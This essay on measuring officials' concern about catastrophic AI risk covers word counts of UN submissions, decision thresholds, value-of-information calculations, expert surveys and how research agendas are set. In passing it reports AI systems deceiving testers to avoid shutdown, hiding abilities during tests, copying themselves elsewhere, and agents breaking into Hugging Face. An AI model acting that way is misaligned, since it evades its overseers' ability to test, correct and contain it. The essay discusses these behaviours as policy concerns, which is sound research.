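Coxon's warning was not the only cause. On 3 September, five days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). LaCasse linked the new proposals to the summer's hacking incidents (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). When seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House called for legislation on 16 September, their main example was the attack on Hugging Face. Still, so many members spoke within three days of Coxon's post that it probably set off much of the reaction. The change may not last. Transformer announced in June 2025 that Washington was waking up to AGI, but seven months later Roe could find only about 20 members who took it seriously.

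IST closed its survey of national security practitioners on 15 July, eight weeks before Coxon's post. If officials' beliefs changed in September, their July answers are out of date. If officials only started saying what they already thought, an anonymous survey in July would still be accurate, and would have found the concern before any tracker could. There is some evidence that members had concerns they had not widely voiced. Lawmakers had met before September for a discussion that turned to fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a news story on the website of the Office of Rep. Min.

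IST's respondents probably learned little from Coxon's post, because nearly all of them already knew the field and would have heard that some developers fear their own products. The attack on Hugging Face is more likely to have changed their answers.

### Counting words in submissions to the United Nations

Researchers can count words instead of using a rubric. The CeSIA essay searched for exact strings of letters in 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on governing AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions (34%), "superintelligence" in 15 (1%) and "takeover" in one. The essay took these counts as evidence that almost nobody in the consultation talks about existential risk.

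A reader using the name cloud objected that many submissions discussed the danger in different terms. Cloud had Claude check every submission for concern about loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar, and it flagged 108 (7%). The African Union, for example, warned that AI systems might deceive their testers to avoid being shut down. The essay's author replied that loss of control differs from existential risk. The author then used a language model to reread 64 submissions that an earlier analysis had tagged for AI pursuing its own goals. About nine were explicitly about extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

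The counts of one, nine and 108 measure different things. If the nine are correct, a search for "takeover" found at most one in nine of the submissions it was meant to find. Nine could be too low, since the author reread only 64 submissions and others may have raised extinction for different reasons. The essay's claim that under 1% of submissions are explicitly existential holds up reasonably well, but its keyword search was poor evidence for it. Comparing "cyber" with "takeover" is also unfair, because "cyber" matches cybersecurity, cybercrime and cyberbullying, while "takeover" is one of many ways to describe a disaster.

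Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of officials' beliefs, because most submissions came from organisations hoping to influence governments. Some public bodies also took part, including South Korea's AI safety institute. The counts are better evidence of what UN officials were reading.

### When statements and beliefs differ

Some people are more worried than they sound. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees feared looking foolish if they talked about catastrophe, and organisations can have the same fear. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risk because the drafters worried that an official who disagreed about one would stop reading. Someone grading the submission would have found no sign of the concern that, according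 to the essay, the groups held privately.

Politicians also have reasons to sound less worried than they are. An expert at the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry was putting a tremendous amount of money into the 2026 elections, and that this affected members of Congress.

Others may sound more worried than they are. Coxon's warning came two months before an election, as public hostility to AI was growing. Democrats used it to attack Republicans for doing nothing. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism", though he had an interest in saying so. A member who gains votes from a warning may still believe it, but the incentive makes the warning weaker evidence of belief.

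The likelihood ratio measures how much weaker the evidence is. In an example with invented percentages, 20% of members are seriously worried about an AI catastrophe, both in a period when speaking out invites ridicule and in one when it wins votes.

| | Speaking out invites ridicule | Speaking out wins votes |
|---|---|---|
| Worried members who speak out | 20% | 60% |
| Other members who speak out | 2% | 30% |
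| Likelihood ratio of speaking out | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that a member who speaks out is worried | 71% | 33% |
| Chance that a silent member is worried | 17% | 12.5% |

Three times as many worried members speak out in the second period, but a member who speaks out is less likely to be worried than one who did so in the first. Silence becomes slightly better evidence that a member is unworried, because worried members have less reason to keep quiet. A tracker that graded the same words the same way in August and late September would miss these changes.

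Support for a measure can mislead in the same way. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon, but supported a select committee on AI because it would save their staff from having to learn the subject. A rubric that treated support for the select committee as a sign of concern would have graded this lawmaker as worried.

For some purposes, such as predicting a vote, the public position matters more than the private one. A senator who has promised on television to support compulsory testing may vote for it even if she thinks the danger is exaggerated, because breaking the promise would hurt her politically. But a researcher who wants to know whether a new finding would change the senator's mind needs to know what the senator actually believes.

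Votes can show whether politicians act on what they say. A commenter on Roe's post who had recently started working in politics warned that members can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since every bill has some flaw they can use as an excuse. So far there have been few informative votes on AI. Mathur mentions votes of 99–1 and 409–2 on AI measures, but near-unanimous votes can't show which members are worried.

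## Working out which research could change a decision

A study changes an official's decision only if it moves her estimate of the risk across the threshold at which she would act. A short calculation gives that threshold, and another identifies which officials a given study could move across it.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Suppose a hazard, if it is real, will cause a loss L. A safeguard costs C and prevents a share r of the loss. An official whose credence in the hazard is p expects to lose pL without the safeguard, and (1 − r)pL + C with it. The safeguard is worth taking if prL, the loss she expects it to prevent, is greater than C. That is the case when

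p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is her action threshold. If compulsory testing of AI models costs $1 billion and would prevent half of a $40 billion loss, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 40), or 5%.

Evidence about the hazard changes p, but other research can change the threshold. An official who puts p at 2% would not require the tests. If engineers halved the cost of testing and improved the tests so that they prevented 80% of the loss, the threshold would fall to about 1.6%, and she would require them even though her estimate of p had not changed. An official who puts p at 0.1% would require them only if the cost fell from $1 billion to below $20 million, with r still at 0.5.

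Officials with the same credence can have different thresholds. One who expects a fight with the AI companies may count the political damage as part of C, and one who considers only harm to her own country will use a smaller L. The formula also treats each hazard separately, which can mislead. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, if society removed the threat of catastrophic climate change, it should become somewhat less willing to pay for protection against asteroids. The threshold for an AI safeguard may therefore depend partly on how well governments are handling other dangers.

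### One study and four officials

Suppose a study tests whether the hazard is real. The probability of a positive result is 0.8 if the hazard is real and 0.2 if it is not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a negative result has a ratio of 0.25.

The official at 2% starts with odds of 2 to 98. A positive result raises them to 8 to 98, a credence of about 7.5%, so she now requires the tests. She still thinks the result is probably a false alarm, but if it isn't, the tests would prevent a loss 20 times their cost.

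| Official's credence | After a positive result | After a negative result | What the study can change | Value by her own credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% | Nothing | 0 |
| 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% | A positive result makes her require the tests | $0.11 billion |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% | A negative result makes her drop them | $0.34 billion |
| 30% | 63% | 9.7% | Nothing | 0 |

The last column is the value of information. The official who gives the hazard a 2% chance of being real expects a positive result with probability 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2, or 0.212, and would spend $1 billion if she got one. The probability that the hazard is real and the study detects it is 0.016, and in that case she saves $20 billion. On average she gains 0.016 × 20 − 0.212, or about $0.11 billion. A study that was never wrong would be worth $0.38 billion to her.

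A positive result changes decisions only for people whose credence is between about 1.3% and 5%, and a negative result only for those between 5% and about 17%. The outer limits come from dividing and multiplying the odds at the threshold (5 to 95) by 4. A better study could change more people's decisions. If it reported danger with probability 0.9 when the hazard was real and 0.09 when it was not, the limits would be about 0.5% and 32%.

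Even the better study would not change the decision of the official at 0.1%, who needs a likelihood ratio of about 53. Three positive results from studies of the original quality would be enough if the studies were independent, because their likelihood ratios would multiply to 64 (4 × 4 × 4). If three teams used the same flawed test, the second and third results would add little to the first. These calculations assume that officials update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and real officials often don't.

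### Counting the officials a study could reach

A survey of credences shows how many officials are in each band. For example, a survey might cover 200 officials who each run a separate agency and all have a 5% threshold.

| Credence | Officials | Effect of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.3% | 80 | None |
| 1.3% to 5% | 50 | A positive result would make them act |
| 5% to 17% | 40 | A negative result would make them stop |
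| Above 17% | 30 | None |

The study could change the decisions of 90 officials, though no single result would change them all. A researcher who puts the probability of the hazard at 10% would give a positive result a probability of 0.26. Based on these probabilities, the study would on average lead 13 officials to start acting and about 30 to stop. This might unpleasantly surprise someone who hoped to get more agencies to act.

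A surveyor couldn't make this table from an average credence or from answers in wide ranges. IST's published shares at or above 5% and 10%, for example, don't show how many respondents were between 1.3% and 5%. People also like round numbers, so many might answer exactly 5%, and a small change in a threshold near that number would reclassify them all. The surveyor also has to ask the same people for their thresholds. If half of a group has a credence of 2% and half has a threshold of 3%, it matters a great deal whether those are the same people.

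When officials decide together, a study that changes some of their minds may not change the outcome. Suppose a committee of nine is voting on compulsory testing, and each member supports it if their credence in a catastrophe is above 5%. Four members have credences of 30%, 20%, 10% and 8%, and the other five are at 0.5%, so the rule fails by one vote. A negative result from a study would turn two supporters into opponents, but the rule would fail anyway. A positive result would leave the five opponents below 2%, so they would still vote against it. The study is therefore worthless for this vote, because a majority needs five votes and the study can't raise the fifth-highest credence above 5%.

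### Whose credence should guide funding

The official, who gives the hazard a 2% chance of being real, values the study at $0.11 billion. For the same study and the same official, a researcher who gives the hazard a 10% chance calculates a value of 0.08 × 20 − 0.26, or $1.34 billion, because he thinks it more likely that the hazard is real and that the study will detect it.

Most of that comes from correcting what he sees as the official's mistake. He thinks she should already require the tests, which would be worth 0.1 × 20 − 1, or $1 billion. If a conversation led her to adopt his credence, he would get that $1 billion without any study. The study would then add only $0.34 billion, from the chance that a negative result would show the tests to be unnecessary.

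A study that is valuable by a decision-maker's credence can have negative value by someone else's. Suppose an official puts the probability of the hazard at 10% and would drop the tests after a negative result, while a researcher puts it at 30%. The researcher would still put it at 9.7% after that result, so he would regard dropping the tests as an error. The study is worth $0.34 billion by the official's credence but does $0.58 billion of harm by the researcher's.

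Funders need both the official's credence and the best available estimate of the risk, which is usually not the official's. The official's credence determines what she will do after each result. If she would do the same thing whatever the study found, as the official at 0.1% would, the study has no value through her, no matter whose credence the funder uses. The funder needs the best available estimate to work out how likely each result is and how much good a changed decision would do.

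A funder who is too worried will overvalue anything that might worry others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recommends that people in such a disagreement consider their own fallibility and adjust towards the others' views. It cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current credences, but notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. A funder could still compromise by taking the geometric mean of his odds and the official's. For credences of 2% and 10%, this gives about 4.5%, which makes the study worth $0.5 billion.

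Often the funder doesn't need to choose between the two credences. Most studies of AI cost far less than $110 million, so this one would be worth funding under either. The choice matters more when several studies compete for the same money, or when a funder is tempted to avoid a study because it might reassure people. If funders often avoided such studies, officials would have good reason to discount the alarming results that did get published. It would help to commit, before the study begins, to publishing the result either way.

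### Barrett's value of information

The threshold formula requires a figure for L, which is hard to give for a global catastrophe. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, noted that published estimates of the value of preventing one run from $10 billion to infinity. With C at $1 billion and r at 0.5, the action threshold could therefore be anywhere from 20% down to zero. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.)

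Barrett avoided the problem by comparing how much each safeguard reduces the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. Let *b* be the option that looks best before the research and *a* the one that looks best afterwards. Each has a cost c and reduces the probability by d. He asked how much a buyer could pay for the research, w, and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as before:

d_b / c_b = d_a / (c_a + w)

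Solving for w and averaging over the possible findings gives the value of the research:

E[c_b × d_a / d_b − c_a]

Suppose a $10 million testing programme would lower the annual probability of catastrophe by 2 in a million, and research reveals a different programme that costs the same but lowers it by 3 in a million. At the first programme's rate, a reduction of 3 in a million would cost $15 million. The second programme costs $10 million, so the research was worth up to $5 million.

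Barrett illustrated the formula with two ways of protecting humanity. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion, and stockpiling a year's food for everyone would cost $1.8 trillion. He described uncertain quantities with probability distributions and ran 10,000 simulations. When the analysis covered only asteroids and comets, tracking reduced risk about 20 times as much per dollar as stockpiling. Once he included nuclear war, which a food stockpile would also help people survive, stockpiling was about two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking.

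| | Without nuclear war | With nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Best option on average | Asteroid tracking | Food stockpiling |
| Chance that another option is really better | 0.1% | 20% |
| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

He stressed that the model was only an illustration, but the two columns show that an analyst can misjudge the value of research by leaving out a hazard that the same safeguard would reduce. For AI, stronger computer security might protect against both criminals and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, so an analyst who studied only one of these dangers would undervalue the security.

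The $400 million figure is odd because perfect information would change the choice in only one case in a thousand. Unlike the usual value of information, Barrett's formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same. Someone choosing research to influence officials should therefore look at the middle row of the table as well as the bottom one.

His method also can't show whether the best option is worth buying, because it assumes the buyer will purchase whatever reduces the risk most cheaply. An official deciding whether to act still needs some estimate of L. Barrett acknowledges that no single well-funded actor mainly aims to reduce global catastrophic risk, and that real decision-makers have limited budgets and competing goals. His figures assume perfect information, so they are upper limits on what real studies are worth.

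### Scoring questions by how far the answers would move people

The Forecasting Research Institute has approached the problem by studying beliefs. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely after the institute's 2022 tournament, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments.

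The institute then looked for the sources of the disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been about things they did not expect to learn by 2030. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed in December 2025.

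In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to use interviews to find questions whose answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked each person to name an event that was at least 10% likely by a given year and would change that probability a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of several such events in sequence, with the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

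To score a question, the team asked a person for the probability of extinction, P(U), the probability that the event would happen, P(c), and the probability of extinction if it did, P(U|c). The score is how far the person expects the answer to move her:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, KL(q, p) is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Someone who starts near 0% or 100% has little uncertainty to remove, so the team also divided each person's score by the highest score possible for that person. The result is the percentage of their uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

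Eight superforecasters scored the top questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The highest-scoring interview question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The highest-scoring website question, at 0.28%, was whether developers would solve the alignment of superintelligence. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times higher on average (p = 0.025). They scored eleven times higher for later dates, but that difference was not statistically significant. With only eight raters, one person's scores can change an average substantially.

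Experts and superforecasters agreed that the most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic rights, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. If this happened, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would rise about 13-fold from 0.25%, and the experts' would nearly double from 16.8%. Among the other questions, the superforecasters preferred those about concrete harm, while the experts also valued those about alignment. Officials who think like the superforecasters might therefore learn more from a study of real incidents than from a study of whether alignment methods work.

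To narrow down their 75 questions, McCaslin and colleagues had five people who knew the experts' views well predict which questions the experts would find informative. The predictions correlated only weakly with the experts' own scores. A question about AI systems making purchases, which the team had drawn at random from those with poor predicted scores, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. If people who knew these experts' views well could not tell what would change their minds, a researcher who guesses what would change a minister's mind will probably do no better.

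The score measures how much a study would move someone's beliefs, which can happen without changing their decision. In the example of the four officials, the study would remove about 27% of the uncertainty for the official at 30% and about 17% for the official at 2%. The score is therefore higher for the official at 30%, even though that official's decision can't change. The score suits the purpose of McCaslin and colleagues, who wanted questions that would reveal why people hold their views. A researcher trying to influence policy would also have to take into account each official's action threshold.

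The same problem affects the value of discrimination, their measure of how well a question would resolve a disagreement. It is two people's current disagreement, measured with the same divergence, minus the disagreement they should expect to have once the question is answered. Yet two people can come to agree on what to do even as their probabilities move further apart. After a positive result, the official goes from 2% to 7.5% and the researcher from 10% to 31%, so the gap grows from 8 points to about 23, but both are now above 5%, so both want the tests.

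Forecasting questions also differ from research proposals because people can often answer them only by waiting. Learning that AI has caused large-scale deaths would change almost anyone's mind, but too late to prevent those deaths. The best research topics are questions whose answers would change officials' minds and that someone can answer early, such as whether a model already has the capabilities that would make such an event possible.

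The Forecasting Research Institute now also produces conditional policy forecasts to identify promising policies, according to its *About FRI*. Asking how likely a harm is with and without a policy amounts to estimating r. Some of the original questions are also open to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of ten that runs until 2100. Nobody seems to have published scores of this kind for serving officials.

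### What 272 experts ranked highest

To find out where officials differ from experts, a researcher needs comparable answers from experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, is the largest recent source. The researchers questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers.

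For each risk in their field, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm up to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy. They did this twice, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

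| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |

Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance with them. The intervals in the table overlap so much that the order of the four risks means little.

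The last column, calculated from the other two, gives a rough value of r for the threshold formula. Safeguards against dangerous capabilities would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points. Even if a catastrophe cost only $100 billion, they would be worth about $10 billion over the five years. But Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. An official would need a more specific study to learn what a particular testing rule would achieve.

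These probabilities can't be compared with officials' answers about ten million deaths, because here a financial loss with no deaths could count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about earlier forecasting tournaments, which gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 but used thresholds such as 800 million deaths.

Rankings are easier to compare. When each expert chose three top concerns from all 24 risks, the most common were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). IST's national security practitioners also ranked deliberate misuse first, followed by disinformation. Their top three did not include concentration of power, and their third choice, humans gradually ceding agency to AI, was not in the experts' top five.

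Differences in the questions could explain much of this. The practitioners were choosing threats to US national security, and someone might think concentrated power is a grave danger to democracy without considering it a national security threat. The panel's own rankings also varied with the question, with overreliance on AI coming eighth among its top concerns but twentieth by severity. The two groups also overlap. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included policymakers from national governments, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, first author on the IST survey, is one of the study's many co-authors.

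### When a gap calls for research and when for communication

A real gap between officials and experts can have several causes, and new research would help with only some of them.

| Why the official and the experts differ | What would help |
|---|---|
| The experts largely agree, and she has not seen their evidence | Communication |
| The experts disagree among themselves, on both sides of her threshold | New research on the hazard |
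| She accepts the hazard but thinks the safeguard is weak or too expensive | Research on r or C |
| She accepts the same facts but would tolerate more risk | Political argument; a study would probably not help |
| The surveys defined the risk differently | A better question |

In the calculation for the official at 2%, if the researcher's 10% rests on evidence that most experts accept, explaining that evidence to her could produce $1 billion of the $1.34 billion at a fraction of the cost of a study. If the 10% is only his hunch, she has no good reason to adopt it, and new evidence is the proper way to change her estimate.

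There is no single expert view on the risk of human extinction to communicate. In the conditional trees study, the experts' average estimate was 16.8% and the superforecasters' was 0.25%, even though the eight superforecasters had already discussed the subject at length with concerned experts. An official who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably keep that estimate after reading both groups' arguments, so new evidence is more useful here than another summary of the debate.

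The experts in the Delphi study agreed much more about who is vulnerable to the risks. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when 90% of ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached a consensus in 81% of cases where their median rating for a group, such as AI users, was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". An official who doubted one of the extreme ratings could start with the experts' reasons, while the moderate ratings are a better source of research topics. A consensus can still be wrong, especially if everyone relies on the same few studies, so a researcher should check the evidence for it before presenting it to an official as settled.

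## Asking officials which research they need

Researchers can write their research questions with officials instead of guessing which findings would help. An official may know that a regulation comes up for review in March, or that nobody in her department can check a company's safety claims, and a survey of her probability estimates would not reveal either fact.

### Writing the questions together

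William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues developed a procedure for asking officials which research they need. Participants collect hundreds of candidate questions, vote on them, and then cut and rewrite them at a workshop. Researchers have used the procedure for agriculture, poverty and the Antarctic, and *A Collaboratively-Derived Science-Policy Research Agenda* (Sutherland, Bellingan and colleagues, 2012) applied it to science policy.

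Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021), in *80 questions for UK biological security*, applied the procedure to threats that include pandemics and engineered pathogens. They had four stages:

1. **Invite.** In April 2019 a panel of six invited 59 people, and 41 accepted. They came from 12 universities, five government agencies, five other institutes and one business, and one was a parliamentarian.
2. **Collect.** The panel asked each participant for 5 to 25 questions. Participants consulted another 168 experts, and after merging overlapping questions the team had 450, in six categories.
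3. **Vote.** Participants picked the best 10% in every category they knew well enough, and 32 of them voted.
4. **Cut and rewrite.** In July, 35 participants met for a day. Small groups reworded the questions and graded them gold, silver or bronze, and a final session of the whole workshop settled on 80.

Each question had to have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements and that a realistic research project could find. Kemp and colleagues deliberately mixed policymakers, who could say which questions mattered to them, with researchers, who could point out which ones the literature had already answered.

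A Canadian exercise, *Generation of Priority Research Questions to Inform Conservation Policy and Management*, also discouraged questions answerable with "yes", "no" or "it depends". That rule suits a long-term research programme better than an official with one decision to make, who may need a yes-or-no answer to a question such as "Can this model help an amateur make a pathogen?"

Some of the 80 questions do not meet the criteria. One is what principles the UK should adopt for newly created species, such as revived extinct ones, and the answer depends on values. Another is what analysis would be needed to understand the security risks where biology and computing meet, so its answer would be a list of further questions.

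Eight people, a quarter of the voters, also had nearly half the influence on the ranking because they voted in all six categories and cast 48 of the 103 category ballots. The workshop could overrule the ranking, but members of the panel that had chosen the invitees also ran the sessions. Academics probably outnumbered officials too, in which case the final list partly reflects what academics think officials should want. Anyone repeating the exercise for AI could easily fix this by counting the officials' votes separately.

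Kemp and colleagues report that the Antarctic exercise significantly influenced policy, research practice and funding. This is hard to verify because nobody knows what the funders would have chosen to fund without the list.

### Areas of Research Interest

British government departments publish lists of their research questions, called Areas of Research Interest. According to the Government Office for Science's *Areas of research interest*, they began doing so in 2017, after the scientist Paul Nurse, in a review of the UK's research councils, called for a statement of the whole government's research needs.

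The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024) listed eleven questions about assessing AI risks and preparing for them. It wanted to know which indicators would warn of "new risks hitherto unidentified", how to tell whether AI or something else had caused a harm, and whether AI companies have enough incentive to prevent risks. None of the eleven questions mentions loss of control, though several are broad enough to include it. One question, on how to ensure that the use of AI is ethical, would have failed Kemp and colleagues' test because its answer depends on values.

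The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, 2026) published its first list of research questions on 11 May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The questions include how AI affects elections, how large technology companies influence international norms on AI ethics, and which kinds of international collaboration work for regulating emerging technologies. The themes on security, governance and technology contain no question about losing control of AI.

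Officials at the FCDO may still have been thinking about loss of control. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia*, a largely favourable 2026 assessment of the lists, reports concerns that departments may leave out needs that touch on national security or sensitive political priorities. A department worried that a hostile state could steal a particular company's models would have good reason not to publish a question about it. The lists are therefore better evidence of what officials want to know about the economy than about catastrophic risks.

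Some officials also told the institute that the lists seemed abstract compared with the current issues taking up their time. Publishing a list may achieve little unless someone follows it up. The Department for Work and Pensions tours research institutions with its list and holds workshops, and one result was a collaborative PhD on algorithmic bias.

The institute also cites a 2024 study which found that 81% of the areas of interest matched at least one grant from UK Research and Innovation, a public funder. This suggests that officials could often start with existing research. But one matching grant is weak evidence that a question has been covered, particularly one as broad as whether AI affects national productivity, and the grant-holder may be answering a different version of it.

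### Research agendas for AI safety

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is probably the closest recent equivalent for AI. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's information technology ministry.

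Officials took part, but the document is a consensus among experts about technical research. A separate note sorts the agreed priorities by policy area, such as biological security or loss of control. The note translates a scientific agenda for policymakers after it was agreed, whereas Kemp and colleagues asked people in government for questions at the start. A scientifically important priority may not match any decision that an official currently faces.

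Government institutes also pose their own research questions. In February 2026 an international network of them, including Britain's AI Security Institute, published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Their staff are often technical specialists, so their questions are a good guide to what a government's testers need. A minister deciding whether to give those testers legal powers may need different research.

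*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists about 400 questions written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The team says this is far too much work for it to do alone, and that many of the questions are a step or two away from being well-defined projects. Officials could help with both problems by voting on the questions and rewriting the ones they select. A list of this length should be manageable, since Kemp and colleagues' participants worked with 450 questions.

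### Matching supply to demand

*The Neglected Heart of Science Policy* (Sarewitz and Pielke, 2007) describes research in terms of supply and demand. Scientists supply knowledge, and people who want information for their decisions make up the demand. Funders usually think hard about the supply but know much less about the demand.

Their main example is climate science. The US Global Change Research Program spent more than $25 billion between 1989 and 2003, aiming to give decision-makers usable knowledge. If its scientists had any decision in mind, it was the negotiation of a global emissions treaty. Farmers, city planners, insurers and power companies also make decisions that depend on the climate, but such people had little input when the programme planned its future research in 2003.

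Sarewitz and Pielke propose finding out what different users of research need and can use, and comparing that with what researchers produce. They would also study the agencies and committees that decide what gets funded. *Regulating AI* (2026) likewise uses reports from US state AI committees to compare the risks that policymakers prioritise with those that researchers in human-computer interaction discuss.

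The overlay produces a two-by-two table that Sarewitz and Pielke call the "missed opportunity" matrix. One axis is whether useful research exists, and the other is whether users can benefit from it. Opportunities are missed in two of the four cells: where users could benefit from research that nobody has done, and where the research exists but users cannot or do not use it. Three questions about AI risk might fit as follows, though these placements are judgements and an official with inside knowledge might change them.

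| Question | Does useful research exist? | Could officials use it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can a government rehearse its plans for an AI crisis? | Yes, from exercises for other emergencies | Yes | Staff time to run the exercises |
| How well do a company's safeguards work? | Partly, inside the company | Not without access | A right to see the results, or to test independently |
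| How can a government test a model that can tell when it is being tested? | Not enough | Yes, if it has its own testers | New research |

DSIT asked a version of the first question. The second responds to policymakers' limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well their safeguards work, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The third is a specific case of DSIT's question about which risk assessment methods suit AI, and Casper and colleagues make it a priority.

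An official who asks for "independent capacity to test AI systems" could have either of the last two questions in mind. IST's respondents rated testing highly, but their ratings don't show whether they lack access to models or lack good tests. Another research paper on testing won't help much if they lack access, and a law that gives inspectors access to every model could falsely reassure them if the tests are unreliable. A funder should ask officials which they mean before paying for either.

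In the remaining cell, the research doesn't exist and officials couldn't use it if it did. A method for verifying an AI treaty would belong there if governments had no interest in a treaty. A funder who supported only research that officials can use today would not pay for this work, and would have nothing to offer if governments became interested later.

### How far research should follow demand

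The main argument for doing the research officials ask for is that people are more likely to use findings that answer a question they already have. Sarewitz and Pielke support this with studies of technological innovation, in which successful projects always had continuing communication between the producers and users of knowledge. One of their examples is American agriculture, where research stations and extension services connected scientists with farmers, although scientists who wanted to keep their autonomy resisted at first.

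This is fairly good evidence about farming and weaker evidence about government. A farmer who asks for a hardier crop will usually plant it because she profits from it, whereas a minister can commission a study and ignore the result. In the climate case, American politicians justified research spending largely on the grounds that they needed better information before deciding on emissions, but such a request can also be a way to delay a decision. A researcher can check for this by asking the official in advance which results would change what she does.

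The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi rejected demand as a guide to research. In 1962 he argued that scientists advance knowledge most efficiently when they choose their own problems, and that steering them towards other purposes only diverts them from advancing knowledge. Others who favour scientific autonomy add that basic research fills a reservoir of knowledge that society can draw on later, and that nobody can predict which research will prove useful.

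Sarewitz and Pielke accept that fundamental discoveries can have unforeseen uses over several decades. But they point out that funders work on shorter timescales and invariably choose basic research with some area of application in mind. Timescales matter even more for AI, because IST's median respondent expected AGI-like systems by 2032. If that is right, a discovery that becomes useful in 2050 will be too late to make the arrival of those systems safer. McNie, Parris and Sarewitz, in *User Engagement and Scientific Research*, add that directing research towards practical ends need not prevent fundamental discoveries.

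A more serious objection is that officials can't request research on hazards they have never heard of. An official who does not know that a model may hide its abilities during a test will not ask for a way to detect this. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined speeches, press releases and national AI strategies from African governments, and concluded that these governments give a lot of attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to its safety. A research agenda based on such documents would contain little about catastrophic risk, however large the risk.

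It helps to have researchers participate because they can propose and explain hazards before anyone votes. Organisers can also collect emerging hazards separately. An Israeli exercise, *Priority Questions and Horizon Scanning for Conservation*, asked participants to choose 10 emerging topics as well as 50 research questions. In the preliminary round, 19 people voted on the questions but only 10 people voted on the emerging topics, so organisers may have to work harder to draw attention to unfamiliar problems.

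Officials' questions can also change faster than researchers can answer them. DSIT's 2024 list was mostly meant for work due in the next two to five years, and it described the new AI Safety Institute. By February 2025 the government had decided to rename it the AI Security Institute and focus it more on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). A doctoral student who had chosen a topic from the list would have been about a year into the work by then. Departments can also leave old lists in place. Guidance suggests updating them roughly every three years, but the Home Office has not updated its list since June 2019.

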